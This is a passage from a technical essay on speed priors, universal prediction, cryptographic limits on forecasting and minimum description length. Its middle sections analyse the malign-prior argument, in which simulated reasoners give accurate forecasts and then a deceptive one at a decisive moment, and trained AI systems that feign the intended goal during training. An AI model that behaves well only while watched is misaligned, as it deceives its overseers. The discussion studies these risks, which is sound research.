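The odds under a speed prior don't change with the purchase either, because they depend on the number of steps, not seconds. But this means convenience doesn't explain the form of the prior. A time limit that depends on how much computation the forecaster can do would be more convenient than a permanent penalty of one bit per doubling of steps.

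S_Kt is also inconvenient to use. Unlike M, it is computable, but the method Filan and colleagues give for computing it takes doubly exponential time. If that meant 2^(2^n) steps for n mornings, a record of ten mornings would need about 10^308 steps. Someone with limited time would do better to run Levin search for as long as they can and forecast with whatever it finds.

### The Great Programmer

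Schmidhuber's own argument for the postulate concerns the origin of the universe. Suppose a program outputs the history of the universe. If the program was chosen at random, we still have to explain the random bits that determined the choice, and random bits have no short explanation. Running every program avoids this problem because no choice is needed. But running every program takes time, so Schmidhuber argues that a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources would use FAST, which computes each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, up to a constant factor.

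An observer inside one of these universes can conclude that the programmer had enough resources to compute her. She doesn't know which phase FAST has reached, or whether the programmer knows she exists, since she may be an accidental by-product of a search for something else. Schmidhuber justifies the postulate by arguing that she can reasonably assume people are less likely to pay for a search the more it costs. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this with the data on an ordinary computer. Most of it took microseconds to compute, a few files took hours, and very few took days.

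The comparison makes it plausible that the probability falls as the required computation rises, but it doesn't establish how fast. Files take seconds to compute because the people who own the computers are impatient, and we know nothing about the patience of a Great Programmer. The rate can change which program is favoured. With each phase half as probable as the last, S_Fast favours program A over program B by 1,000 to one. If each phase were a quarter as probable as the last, the phases would add 300 bits to A's length of 100 and 280 bits to B's length of 120, so the two would tie at 400. If each phase were an eighth as probable, S_Fast would favour B by 1,000 to one. Levin's result shows how to divide a phase among programs, but not how many phases the programmer will run.

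Schmidhuber drew some unusually definite predictions from the postulate, including that the universe is unlikely to last many times longer than it already has. This prediction assumes that later history is about as hard to compute as earlier history. If the early universe was much harder to compute, it could grow far older without reaching a new phase. Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can verify the prediction.

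In beta decay, a free neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at a moment physicists regard as random. Schmidhuber predicts that a short, fast program determines that moment. The digits of π also look random, although a short program computes them. If he is right, the decays of widely separated neutrons might show a common pattern, and so might measurements on entangled particles, which physicists also treat as random. He doesn't expect the program to be obvious, since too simple a universe might contain no observers.

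The penalty for time contributes very little to this prediction. If the decays so far amount to n random bits, a program that contains those bits is n bits longer than one that contains only the laws of physics, and there are 2^n such programs, one for each possible sequence. Under S_Kt, each program's weight falls by a factor of 2^n, but there are 2^n of them, so truly random universes keep a sizeable share of the total weight. Under S_Fast, each program's weight falls by a factor of 2^(2n), so their combined weight falls by a factor of 2^n. The prediction therefore depends on S_Fast's double penalty for length. It also follows almost directly from Schmidhuber's starting assumption that a finite program computes the whole of history without any random input, because beta decay would then have to be pseudorandom.

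Finding the generator would confirm the prediction, but a failed search would not refute it. Schmidhuber admits that there is no known limit on how long the search might take, and that gaps in the data can hide a simple pattern. Anyone who sees every number from 1 to 100 can continue the sequence, but someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 will probably miss the rule.

Running time matters much more to his prediction about quantum computers. The most direct way to simulate n interacting two-state particles on an ordinary computer tracks 2^n numbers, which is infeasible for a few hundred particles. In 2003 Schmidhuber predicted that large-scale quantum computation would not work well, because it would require exponentially growing resources. In the lecture he limits the prediction to universal quantum computers of the kind that could break cryptographic codes, and allows that machines for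 simulating quantum systems may work well. If such a machine broke those codes, it would be strong evidence against the postulate, unless someone also found a fast way to break them on an ordinary computer.

The same exponential growth is the main objection to the postulate as a claim about the universe. If quantum mechanics is exactly right and there is no fast way to simulate it, a speed prior gives our own universe almost no weight. Taking the logarithm of the running time keeps the penalty to about 300 bits for 300 particles, but for 10^80 particles the penalty is still about 10^80 bits. A hard time limit has the same problem. A commenter on the essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* observes that such a limit will usually exclude the universe we live in.

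Schmidhuber replies that quantum physics does not rule out an underlying deterministic computation that the wave function approximates. That is possible, but it sets a conjecture against a very well-tested theory. Another commenter on the same essay replies that scientists hardly ever compute the full physics. They use approximations that take little compute, and a predictor with limited time could find these too. The first commenter answers that we judge a theory by its own complexity, not by that of the approximations we need to work out its consequences. The theory of evolution, for example, is a set of statements about a history that nobody could simulate in full. A prior that penalizes computation time would give weight to many separate approximations and almost none to the theory that explains why they agree. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the world is like.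 It matters much less for predicting what a stranger will drink at breakfast, because the forecaster would use an approximation anyway.

### Simulated reasoners in the universal prior

The case for protection starts from an argument that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in 2016. Since M ignores running time, a very short program can simulate a whole universe long enough for intelligent life to evolve. Some of that life may then try to influence whoever is using M. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in roughly these steps.

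1. A short program simulates a simple universe and copies its output from some place in it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. Its rules take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. The essay guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for a universe with intelligent life, including the rule for reading the output.
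2. The inhabitants spread through their universe and discover that a short program could generate it. They infer that events at certain easily described places may serve as forecasts for people elsewhere who use M.
3. They simulate other universes, find people who rely on M for important decisions, and write accurate forecasts of those people's data in the right places. Their program therefore keeps its weight as the data come in.
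4. At a decisive moment they write a false forecast that serves their own aims.

A program that stops being accurate need not be longer than one that stays accurate, because the change in step 4 is a decision by the inhabitants and takes no extra code. The error bound for M doesn't rule out this change either, since one misleading forecast adds only a few bits of surprise.

The competing explanation is a program that simulates our own universe and picks out the forecaster's data. This program is not especially short, because it has to specify one camera or keyboard among everything that exists. The inhabitants of the other universe can also concentrate on a small group of targets. The essay's guesses are that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the inhabitants' universe is simple, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating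 on these targets would then give the inhabitants an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. No one has calculated the lengths of the competing programs, so the argument shows that the inhabitants' program could get more weight than the one simulating our universe, but not how much more.

The weakest step seems to be finding the right place to write. Christiano retold the argument as a story in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, and a critic there points out that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't tell from inside it which events get copied to the output. Suppose the machine has 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce. Christiano answers that the inhabitants can ignore the rules they have no way to influence and act on many of the others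 at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized patterns or building vast numbers of cameras. Hardly any output rule would copy the pixels of one particular camera on Earth, so the same difficulty applies to the honest program. The exchange doesn't settle whether the difficulty is greater for the inhabitants or for the honest program.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* accepts that the reasoning has no obvious logical flaw but lists many conditions that would all have to hold. The other universe must be simple and must produce life fairly early. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care about influencing universes they will never visit. Their program also loses weight each time they pass up a chance to interfere. The essay tentatively concludes that M is probably not malign in practice.

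A penalty for running time would count heavily against such a program. Suppose a direct method of forecasting takes 2^40 steps, while the simulated universe takes 2^200 steps before anyone in it writes a forecast. Under S_Kt, the difference adds 160 bits to the program's penalty, several times what it could gain from the choice of targets. Doing all the computing before the first forecast wouldn't help, because both speed priors count every step from the start.

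But the honest simulation of our universe is also very slow, so it loses its weight too. The remaining explanations are fast approximate forecasters, and one of these might be a compact reasoner that has its own aims and didn't have to evolve. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concedes that a universe with very fast reasoners could still dominate. A review posted below it argues that a powerful forecaster needn't simulate other universes in detail to be influenced by them. It could work out in general terms which simple universes would contain simulators and what those simulators would want. On this view, the problem requires only a preference for simple explanations and enough reasoning ability, so speed priors don't escape it.

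A reasoner inside one of a prior's programs can exploit the prior only if it understands the prior well enough to control its forecasts, while using less computation than the person who uses the prior. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant doubts that such a gap in computation exists, and another replies that algorithms for the same problem commonly differ enormously in efficiency. The gap would have to be very wide for S_Kt, because S_Kt's forecasts take so long to compute. Penalizing computation time therefore seems to rule out the version of the argument in which life evolves slowly from simple physics, but not every version.

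The motive for penalizing slow explanations is also a problem. The danger a hypothesis would pose if true is a reason to build a forecaster carefully, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* began from a similar thought, that if M gives simulators serious weight, perhaps we should too. It later concluded that the fault is in M, which leaves out the fact that a forecaster has to run on a computer somewhere in the world it is forecasting. Under M, the data could just as well have come from the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision makers would be a simple explanation of why the data come from a decision maker's sensors. If this diagnosis is right, the remedy is to supply the missing fact, whereas a penalty on computation time only lowers the weight of one bad explanation of it.

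### Brains and neural networks

When the data are someone's decisions, we can assume limited resources without assuming a Great Programmer. A person chooses between tea and coffee within seconds, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. They can't be using a rule that would take their brain a century to apply.

This limit is real, but a speed prior also penalises every doubling of running time below it. Spread over the 1,000 mornings, program A takes about 10^12 steps a morning and program B about 1,000. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, each of which fires at most a few hundred times a second. If we count each firing as a step, which is crude, the brain could run either program within seconds. It could not run a rule that needed 10^30 steps a morning. To prefer B to A, we would need evidence that people avoid extra computation even when they are well below their limit. They probably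 do, since habits are easier than deliberation, but how strongly is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect a penalty of exactly one bit per doubling.

The limit also applies to everything that produced the behaviour, which may include more than the brain. If the person drinks coffee on the days with the highest tides, they may be reading a tide table that took a computer hours to calculate. All that work counts toward the running time of a program that must compute the tides itself. Neurons also work in parallel, so a brain can do a lot of computation in a short time, and a limit on the number of steps is therefore separate from a limit on the number of seconds.

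Engineers can calculate the corresponding limit for a trained neural network exactly. A standard network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so each pass takes a fixed amount of computation. This has brought speed priors into a debate about what training produces. One system might pursue the goal its developers intended, while another pursues a different goal and behaves well only because it recognises that it is in training. If the two behave identically during training, they get identical scores, so something else must determine which one training finds.

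A preference for short descriptions may favour a system that only pretends to have the intended goal over one that has it. The intended goal could be complicated, and a system with almost any other long-term goal would have a reason to behave well until training ended, so training might find a pretender with a simpler goal. A penalty on computation would count against the pretender, because it has to do the same task and also work out what its developers want and whether pretending still serves its own goal.

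*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises a reply by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A fast program can run other programs that are not especially fast. To classify images, for example, it might search for a suitable neural network and then use that network. Requiring a fast network could make the search take longer, so the fastest program overall may use a network that is slower than necessary. If short programs are the easiest to find, a penalty on the outer program's running time becomes a preference for simplicity in the programs it finds, and the pretender regains whatever advantage its simpler goal gave it.

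The strength of the extra-computation argument also depends on how computation is penalized. If pretending adds one part in a thousand to the system's computation, the penalty under S_Kt is log2 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, and the advantage of a goal just one bit shorter would be hundreds of times larger. Under a fixed budget, the extra work carries no penalty if the network has spare capacity. If it has none, the extra work displaces something that would have improved the network's score, and training might then remove the extra work. A penalty on the longest computation leaves room for pretending on easy inputs, while a penalty on the average counts extra work on every input. Ordinary training does not sample from S_Kt or any other speed prior, so which case is closest depends on the network and how its developers train it.

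## What the speed priors can predict, and what noise does to them

A forecaster who uses a speed prior needs to know whether the prior will learn the tea drinker's habits. M's total surprise is guaranteed to exceed that of the true rule by at most the length of the rule. Filan and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for speed priors. Their guarantee for S_Kt covers noisy behaviour, but the one for S_Fast covers only deterministic behaviour.

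### A guarantee for S_Kt

The theorem for S_Kt applies to any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time. Some program must take a record of n mornings and print a number within a constant factor of the record's true probability, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. "Tea with probability 0.9" qualifies, because the calculation takes one multiplication per morning. So does a rule in which the chance of tea depends on the weekday and the last three drinks. A rule whose probabilities can only be found by going through all 2^n possible records does not qualify.

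Each morning the forecaster names a drink and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, which depends on the drink named and the drink taken. The forecaster always names the drink with the lowest expected loss under S_Kt. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities and chooses in the same way. The extra loss from using S_Kt is then at most

2D + 2 × √(L × D),

where D is the expected surprise of the record under S_Kt minus its expected surprise under the true source. D is in units of natural logarithms, so one bit counts as 0.693. Filan and colleagues proved that D grows only in proportion to log n. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n), and the extra loss per morning shrinks towards zero. If the behaviour is deterministic and correct forecasts incur no loss, L is zero and the limit is 2D, so the number of mistakes grows only as log n.

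The proof uses the decoder from the first part of this account, which reads random digits and prints tea and coffee at the right rates. The random digits serve as the noise.

1. For a record x with true probability μ(x), some string of at most -log2 μ(x) + 2 digits makes the decoder print x.
2. Each morning the decoder computes the probabilities of the two possible continuations and compares them with the digits read so far. Its total running time t is polynomial in n and in the number of digits.
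3. A description of the decoder, c bits long, followed by those digits is a program for x on the universal machine. Its weight in S_Kt is at least 2^-(c+2) × μ(x) / t, with t raised to some fixed power to allow for the simulation.
4. The surprise of x under S_Kt therefore exceeds its true surprise by at most c + 2 bits plus a multiple of log2 t. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is proportional to log n.

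Improbable records need more digits and so take longer to decode. But the average surprise of n binary choices is at most n bits, so the extra decoding time doesn't change the result.

The proof works because S_Kt penalises only the logarithm of running time. If the decoder needed 2^n steps, the penalty would be n bits, or one bit per morning. A bound that loose would guarantee nothing, because even a prior that treats every morning as a fair coin flip, and so never learns anything, meets it for every possible source.

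The argument also extends to sources whose probabilities are hard to calculate. Suppose some program turns random digits into the behaviour in polynomial time. Each input that makes this program print x contributes directly to S_Kt(x), and the contributions add up to at least 2^-c × μ(x) divided by a polynomial. This is useful for explaining people, because it is more plausible that a brain is a process that produces choices than that anyone could calculate their exact probabilities.

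For the tea drinker, suppose the decoder takes 100 steps a morning, ignoring the time needed to simulate it. Over 1,000 mornings the excess surprise is at most 40 + 2 + 17 = 59 bits, so D is at most 41. Someone who knows the true rule always predicts tea and is wrong on about 100 mornings. By the theorem, a forecaster using S_Kt makes at most about 210 more mistakes than that. Over 100,000 mornings, the limit is about 1,400 more than the unavoidable 10,000. The real numbers are probably much lower, but the guarantee is weak for the 1,000-morning record, which covers less than three years.

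### Why S_Fast charges twice for noise

The digits fed to the decoder are part of the program, so both priors penalise them. S_Fast doubles the penalty for the whole program, including those digits. The table leaves out running time and the two spare digits.

| Cost in bits | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 40 | 80 |
| Digits that specify the record | 469 | 938 |
| Total | 509 | 1,018 |
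| Excess over the true surprise of 469 | 40 | 549 |

Doubling the 40 bits for the rule does little harm because the rule is counted only once, while the penalty for noise grows every morning. If the record ran to 100,000 mornings in the same proportions, the excess would still be 40 bits under S_Kt, but 46,980 bits under S_Fast.

In general, the proof guarantees only that S_Fast(x) is at least about μ(x)^2 divided by a polynomial. D can then be as large as the entropy of the whole record, which usually grows in proportion to n. With running time included, D is about 395 for the tea drinker's 1,000 mornings, and the formula allows nearly 1,200 extra mistakes in 1,000 forecasts. The limit is more informative when there is little noise. If someone drinks tea 99% of the time, a forecaster using S_Fast will eventually be wrong on at most about 17 mornings in 100.

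The square comes from how S_Fast weights programs, so a better proof could not remove it. Each program's weight contains the factor 2^(-2|p|), or 2^-|p| × 2^-|p|. If the shortest program for x has k bits, the first 2^-|p| is at most 2^-k for every program that outputs x, and the second adds up to at most M(x) over all those programs. So S_Fast(x) is at most 2 × 2^-k × M(x). When the person chooses at random, very few records have a program much shorter than their surprise, and M rarely assigns a record much more than its true probability. S_Fast therefore assigns a typical record little more than μ(x)^2.

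This does not by itself show that the daily forecasts are bad, because a forecast depends only on the ratio between the weights of tea and coffee. Filan and colleagues did not determine how well S_Fast predicts random sources, but they suspected that the guarantee for S_Kt does not hold for S_Fast.

A rough heuristic calculation supports their suspicion but does not prove it. If S_Fast gives every record the square of its true probability, the odds of tea on morning 1,001 are 0.9^2 to 0.1^2, or 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. S_Fast would then forecast a 90% habit at about 99%, a 70% habit at about 84%, and a 50% habit at 50%. The calculation ignores all programs except the decoder. It also ignores that the decoder's inputs have a whole number of digits, which could raise or lower the odds on any particular morning by a factor of up to 16.

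How much this overconfidence matters depends on how the forecast is used. Squaring never changes which drink is more probable, so someone who only has to name the likelier drink would still name tea every morning. They would be wrong 10% of the time, as would someone who knows the true rule.

But suppose a host has to decide whether to brew coffee before the guest comes down. The loss is 1 unit for a wasted pot and 20 for having no coffee when the guest wants it. If the chance that the guest wants coffee is 10%, the host should brew, because the expected loss each morning is 0.9 units with brewing and 2 without. The heuristic suggests that S_Fast would put the chance at 1.2%, which lowers the expected loss from not brewing to 0.24, so a host who relies on S_Fast stops brewing. Over 1,000 mornings this mistake adds about 1,100 units of loss, and a longer record doesn't correct it. The theorem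 for S_Kt covers losses of this kind once they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the heuristic is right, no such theorem can hold for S_Fast.

The doubled penalty does less harm when the task is to rank explanations. "Tea with probability 0.9" still beats the literal list, with a penalty of 1,018 bits against 2,000. Because S_Fast doubles the penalties for both the rule and the noise, it ranks explanations in the same order as M unless running time makes the difference. But it exaggerates the odds by squaring them, so a 5-bit lead that means 32 to one under M means 1,024 to one under S_Fast.

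### If the noise is a program nobody has found

Schmidhuber assumed that a short, fast program computes the whole of history. If so, history contains no true noise, and the double penalty for noise never applies.

On a deterministic sequence that some program p computes in polynomial time, S_Fast has nearly the same guarantee as S_Kt. The program contributes at least 2^(-2|p|) / t to the sum, so the total surprise is at most 2|p| + log2 t bits. As with M, the number of mistakes cannot exceed this total, which grows only as log n. If a 100-bit program printed all 1,000 drinks in 2^20 steps, a forecaster using S_Fast would make at most 220 mistakes, and one using S_Kt at most 120.

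Always naming tea leads to only 100 mistakes over the same period. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure any benefit from the hidden rule in the first 1,000 mornings, even if the rule exists. Over 10,000 mornings, always naming tea would lead to about 1,000 mistakes, while the limit on S_Fast's mistakes would rise to about 223 if the program's running time grew in proportion to the length of the record.

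Taken literally, Schmidhuber's assumption would mean that calling a person's choices "noisy" describes only what the forecaster doesn't know. Even if that is true, the record of drinks need not have a short, fast program of its own. The coffee mornings may depend on the weather, a late milk delivery and how well the person slept. A program that derived all these things from the laws of physics would be extremely slow, so a speed prior could easily give more weight to one that treats the coffee as random and stores the digits.

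So the speed priors can treat behaviour as noisy even if Schmidhuber's assumption is true, provided every program that predicts the coffee is too long or too slow. Under S_Kt, for instance, a 200-bit program for the record beats the noisy rule only if it takes fewer than about 2^328 steps, because the noisy rule's total, including running time, is about 528 bits.

### The cost of computing the forecasts

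Given enough time, we can calculate both speed priors as accurately as we like. We run FAST phase by phase and add up the weights of the programs that print the record, until the remaining programs can't change the total much. This takes very different amounts of time for the two priors.

For S_Fast, all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^-k. Because a program can list the drinks, S_Fast gives any record of n mornings at least about 2^-2n, divided by a polynomial. Slightly more than 2n phases are therefore enough, and they take about 2^2n steps, times a polynomial. For 1,000 mornings that is more than 2^2000 steps.

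For S_Kt, what remains after k phases is only known to be at most 2/(k + 1). There may be 2^(k+1) programs of length k + 1 that each take little longer to run than to read, and S_Kt doesn't penalise their length a second time. Bringing the remainder below 2^-n takes about 2^n phases and something like 2^(2^n) steps. S_Fast does penalise length twice, which spoils its guarantee on noisy behaviour but also makes it much faster to compute.

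A quantum computer would help only a little. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* gives a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speed-up for the speed prior, which would reduce 2^2000 steps to about 2^1000. It also describes an exponential speed-up, but only for a cruder approximation. The probabilities are so small that the error may exceed the result unless one repeats the calculation very many times.

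The priors take less time to compute if the record follows a deterministic rule that runs in polynomial time. The program for the rule then appears in an early phase and gives the record a fairly high weight, so fewer phases are enough. One can then compute S_Fast in polynomial time and S_Kt in exponential time. But the polynomial for S_Fast includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^24 for a 40-bit program. A computer that does a billion steps a second would need tens of millions of years for that factor alone.

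These methods may not be the fastest possible, and Filan and colleagues left a wide gap between their upper and lower limits on computing time. They proved that no method can compute, or even approximate, either prior in polynomial time on every record. Their proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors.

Suppose a program could compute S_Kt's forecasts in polynomial time. The contrary tea drinker from Putnam's argument could run it every morning and take the less probable drink. Running a polynomial-time program once a morning takes polynomial time in total, so the resulting sequence of drinks is deterministic and computable in polynomial time. By the theorem for S_Kt, its forecasts make only logarithmically many mistakes on such a sequence. But the drinker has made every forecast wrong, so no such program exists. The same contradiction rules out a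 polynomial-time approximation that is always within, say, 10% of S_Kt, because the approximation adds only a fraction of a bit to the total surprise and so has the same guarantee. A similar argument works for S_Fast.

No real person could deliberately do the opposite of what S_Kt predicts, because they would first have to compute its forecasts. They could do so with any practical forecaster if they had its program and could run slightly more computation than it uses.

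### Fast prediction and cryptography

The contrary tea drinker defeats one forecasting program at a time, and has to know which one. If modern cryptography is secure, an agent can behave in a way that defeats every fast forecasting program, without knowing which one is being used.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers generally regard them as the minimum requirement for secure ciphers. If they exist, one can build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips.

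Suppose the tea drinker has memorised a 256-bit seed and uses such a generator to pick the coffee mornings, at a rate of one in ten. A short, fast program consisting of the generator and the seed reproduces the record exactly. The theorems guarantee that either speed prior would learn it after a limited number of mistakes. But no efficient forecaster could do noticeably better than predicting tea every morning, because its success would reveal that the choices were not random.

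This is consistent with the result that S_Fast takes only polynomial time on such a record. The seed that protects the secret is part of the program, so the factor 2^(2|p|) is at least 2^512. The time is polynomial in the number of mornings but exponential in the length of the seed.

Finding a short explanation is just as hard as making the forecast. *The program is still there* (2026) states the consequence for strings of N bits. If one-way functions exist, one can generate strings that each have a fast program of only about √N bits, while no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program of N/2 bits. For a million mornings, a program of about 1,000 bits would exist, but an efficient search would have almost no chance of finding even one of 500,000 bits. The result describes what happens as N grows, so it doesn't establish how hard the search is at any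 particular size. Still, it means that a failed search is poor evidence that noise is genuine.

The connection also holds in the other direction. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, proved that efficient prediction of unknown sources is possible on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The one-way functions in the theorem need only be secure for infinitely many key lengths. "On average" means some efficient random process picks the source's hidden starting state, and the forecaster must succeed for most of the states it might pick. The forecaster sees only the outputs, and the source may change its state as it runs. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin had suggested such a result in 1990 without publishing a full proof.

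The forecaster in this theorem needs on the order of s / (ε^2 × δ) observations, where s is the number of bits in the hidden state, ε is the permitted error in the probabilities, and δ is the fraction of cases in which the forecast may fail. With 40 hidden bits and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, that is 40,000 mornings, or about 110 years, up to a constant factor. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) reports that a similar limit holds even for forecasters with unlimited computing power. The amount of data a universal method needs is therefore an obstacle in addition to cryptography.

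A result that holds only on average may not apply to a particular person, whose hidden state might be one of the exceptions. The running time of the 2023 method grows exponentially with computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the record under a time limit, compared with the shortest description without one. An efficient process rarely produces a deep record from scratch, but a source with an unusual hidden state of s bits can produce a record with a depth on the order of s.

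*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives a way round this that works for every source with a short, fast description, provided there is an efficient method of estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. The forecaster divides the record into blocks. To predict a drink in the current block, it runs random programs that can consult all the earlier blocks, and keeps the runs whose output agrees with the current block so far. Without the blocks, the output would have to agree with every morning in the record, which is much harder to achieve.

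Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* why the blocks make the forecaster fast. The length of the source's description limits the total depth of the record. Once the record contains many more blocks than that description has bits, most of the blocks must be shallow, given the ones before them. An efficient version of the sampling works on those shallow blocks. One version runs in polynomial time no matter how small δ is, but it needs more observations than s / (ε^2 × δ). For a choice between two drinks, its proven requirement is larger by a factor of about 1 / (ε^4 × δ^4), ignoring logarithms. Goldberg and colleagues list removing this excess as an open problem.

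If one-way functions exist, however, the assumption behind this method is false. The output of a pseudorandom generator can be produced by a short, fast program, while a string of coin flips almost certainly cannot. Anyone who could estimate program length efficiently could therefore tell the two apart and break the generator. The 2025 theorem shows what a forecaster could do if secure ciphers did not exist, but most cryptographers believe they do.

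Without relying on any unproven assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima also constructed a family of polynomial-time forecasters, with different time limits and levels of accuracy, that can predict the next bit of any source that some other efficient forecaster can predict to every fixed accuracy. Matching other efficient forecasters is a more realistic aim than predicting every source that has a short, fast program, because no efficient forecaster can predict a person who follows a secure pseudorandom generator. Hirahara and Nanashima also showed that a source is predictable by efficient forecasters in this sense exactly when one can compress its output block by block, using the earlier blocks, to nearly the length its entropy allows. The construction is still theoretical, and they warn that a very large constant may make it too slow to use.

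The cryptographic limits apply to forecasting a whole sequence, but some tasks require less. Suppose a fixed rule determines the choice of tea or coffee from the weather, the day of the week and whether there is milk, and the forecaster sees these facts before predicting the drink. The forecaster has to learn the rule but not how the weather works. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a single algorithm for this task that works whatever polynomial-time process produces the circumstances. The fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks towards zero. The rule must come from a class with a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that the rules in the class can sort into tea and coffee in every possible way. The algorithm also requires a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any given set of examples.

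Even this guarantee requires some rule in the class to fit every morning exactly. Voitovych and colleagues show that the method can fail badly if the best rule gets 90% of the mornings right. The method learns by drawing complete imaginary histories from a simulator, and no algorithm that uses only such draws can always come close to the best rule, even for very simple classes. An algorithm that could draw continuations of the actual history would avoid the problem, but drawing them from the universal simulator that covers every polynomial-time process is hard if one-way functions exist.

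## Separating a rule from noise in records of human choice

Few people follow any known rule without exception, so to explain someone's choices we have to decide how much to attribute to a rule and how much to noise. Forecasting doesn't require this decision, because M adds up the weights of whole programs. A 511-bit program for the tea record doesn't mark where the 40-bit rule ends and the digits for the individual mornings begin.

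### Two-part descriptions

A two-part description keeps the rule and the noise apart. The first part states a model H, and the second lists whatever H leaves unexplained. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, recommends the model with the smallest total. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write this total for data x as

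L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) - log2 P(x | H) ],

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H. The 40 + 469 = 509 bits for "tea with probability 0.9" are a sum of this kind.

Suppose that we also have a record of how long the person slept, and that the person drank coffee after all 80 short nights. The rule "coffee after a short night" takes 90 bits, including the rate of coffee on other mornings. It accounts for 80 of the 100 coffee mornings. The other 20 fall among the remaining 920 mornings, which have an entropy of 0.151 bits each, or 139 bits in all.

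| Explanation | Rule (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea with probability 0.9" | 40 | 469 | 509 |
| "Coffee after a short night", with sleep data | 90 | 139 | 229 |
| The same rule without sleep data | 90 + 402 | 139 | 631 |

In the last row, the description has to list which 80 nights were short. This takes 402 bits, more than the rule saves. So the same coffee mornings count as mostly predictable if the observer has a sleep diary, and as noise otherwise.

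With the diary, the sleep rule leads by 280 bits. It still leads under both speed priors, because the rule is quick to apply and S_Fast doubles the length penalty for both explanations. The rule is equally short whether the person wants coffee when tired or chooses it by mistake.

Minimum description length picks one model, whereas M averages over all programs. The two methods are practically equivalent when one model leads by 280 bits, but they can differ when the totals are close. Suppose the sleep rule and "tea with probability 0.9" have equal total description lengths, and the person has just had a short night. The sleep rule gives coffee a probability near 100%, and the other rule gives it 10%. Picking one model means adopting one of these forecasts, while averaging them gives about 55%. Averaging is safer for forecasting, since M's total surprise exceeds the length of the best two-part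 description by at most a constant. But it doesn't produce a single rule to report as the explanation.

### When a real regularity counts as noise

The sleep rule is 50 bits longer than "tea with probability 0.9", so it has to reduce surprise by more than 50 bits to have the shorter total. It reduces surprise by 330 bits over 1,000 mornings, about a third of a bit per morning, so it needs about 150 mornings to make up the difference. After 100 mornings in the same proportions, the sleep rule's total is 104 bits and the other rule's is 87. Under minimum description length, we would then choose "tea with probability 0.9" and treat the eight coffees that followed short nights as noise.

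If ten coffee mornings fell at random among 100, the chance that they would include all eight mornings after short nights is about one in four billion. Most researchers would consider that decisive. The sleep rule's extra 50 bits still outweigh it, because there may be as many as 2^50 rules at most 50 bits longer than the rival, and some of them would fit equally well by luck. That penalty is reasonable if we found the rule by searching through all of them, but too harsh if we suspected sleep from the start. In a language that already has a word for "short night", the rule might be only 15 bits longer than its rival and would overtake it after about 45 mornings.

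A rule can also lose because it applies too rarely. If only 14 of the 1,000 nights were short, and coffee followed all of them, the rule would save 48 bits and lose. With 15 short nights it would save 51 bits and just win. A rule can misfire often and still win. If there were 120 short nights and coffee followed only 80 of them, the total would be about 340 bits, still far below 509.

The opposite mistake, accepting a chance pattern as a rule, is much less common, because if the description language is fixed in advance, random choices hardly ever have a description many bits shorter than their surprisal. So when an analysis of this kind classifies part of someone's behaviour as noise, it shows only that, with that much data, no available rule saved more bits than it took to state.

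### Where the rule ends

The boundary between the sleep rule and its exceptions is obvious because we wrote the rule down before counting the exceptions. If any program can be the rule, the boundary can move. For example, copying the first ten bits of the second part into the rule would make the rule ten bits longer and the second part ten bits shorter.

Andrey Kolmogorov suggested a way to deal with this at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. In his version, the model is a finite set S of possible records that includes the actual record x. The second part gives the position of x in a list of the set's members, which takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function gives the smallest second part that is possible with a model of at most α bits:

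h_x(α) = min{ log2 |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

With almost no bits for the model, the tea drinker's set must contain all possible records of 1,000 mornings, and the second part of the description, which identifies the actual record within the set, takes 1,000 bits. With about 40 bits, the model can limit the set to records with exactly 100 coffees. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* uses a description of this form, which gives the number of 1s in a string and then the string's position among those with the same number of 1s. Here the position takes 464 bits. If we also have the sleep data, a 90-bit model reduces the second part to 136 bits. If the coffee mornings have no further pattern, each bit added to the model after that saves at most one bit in the second part.

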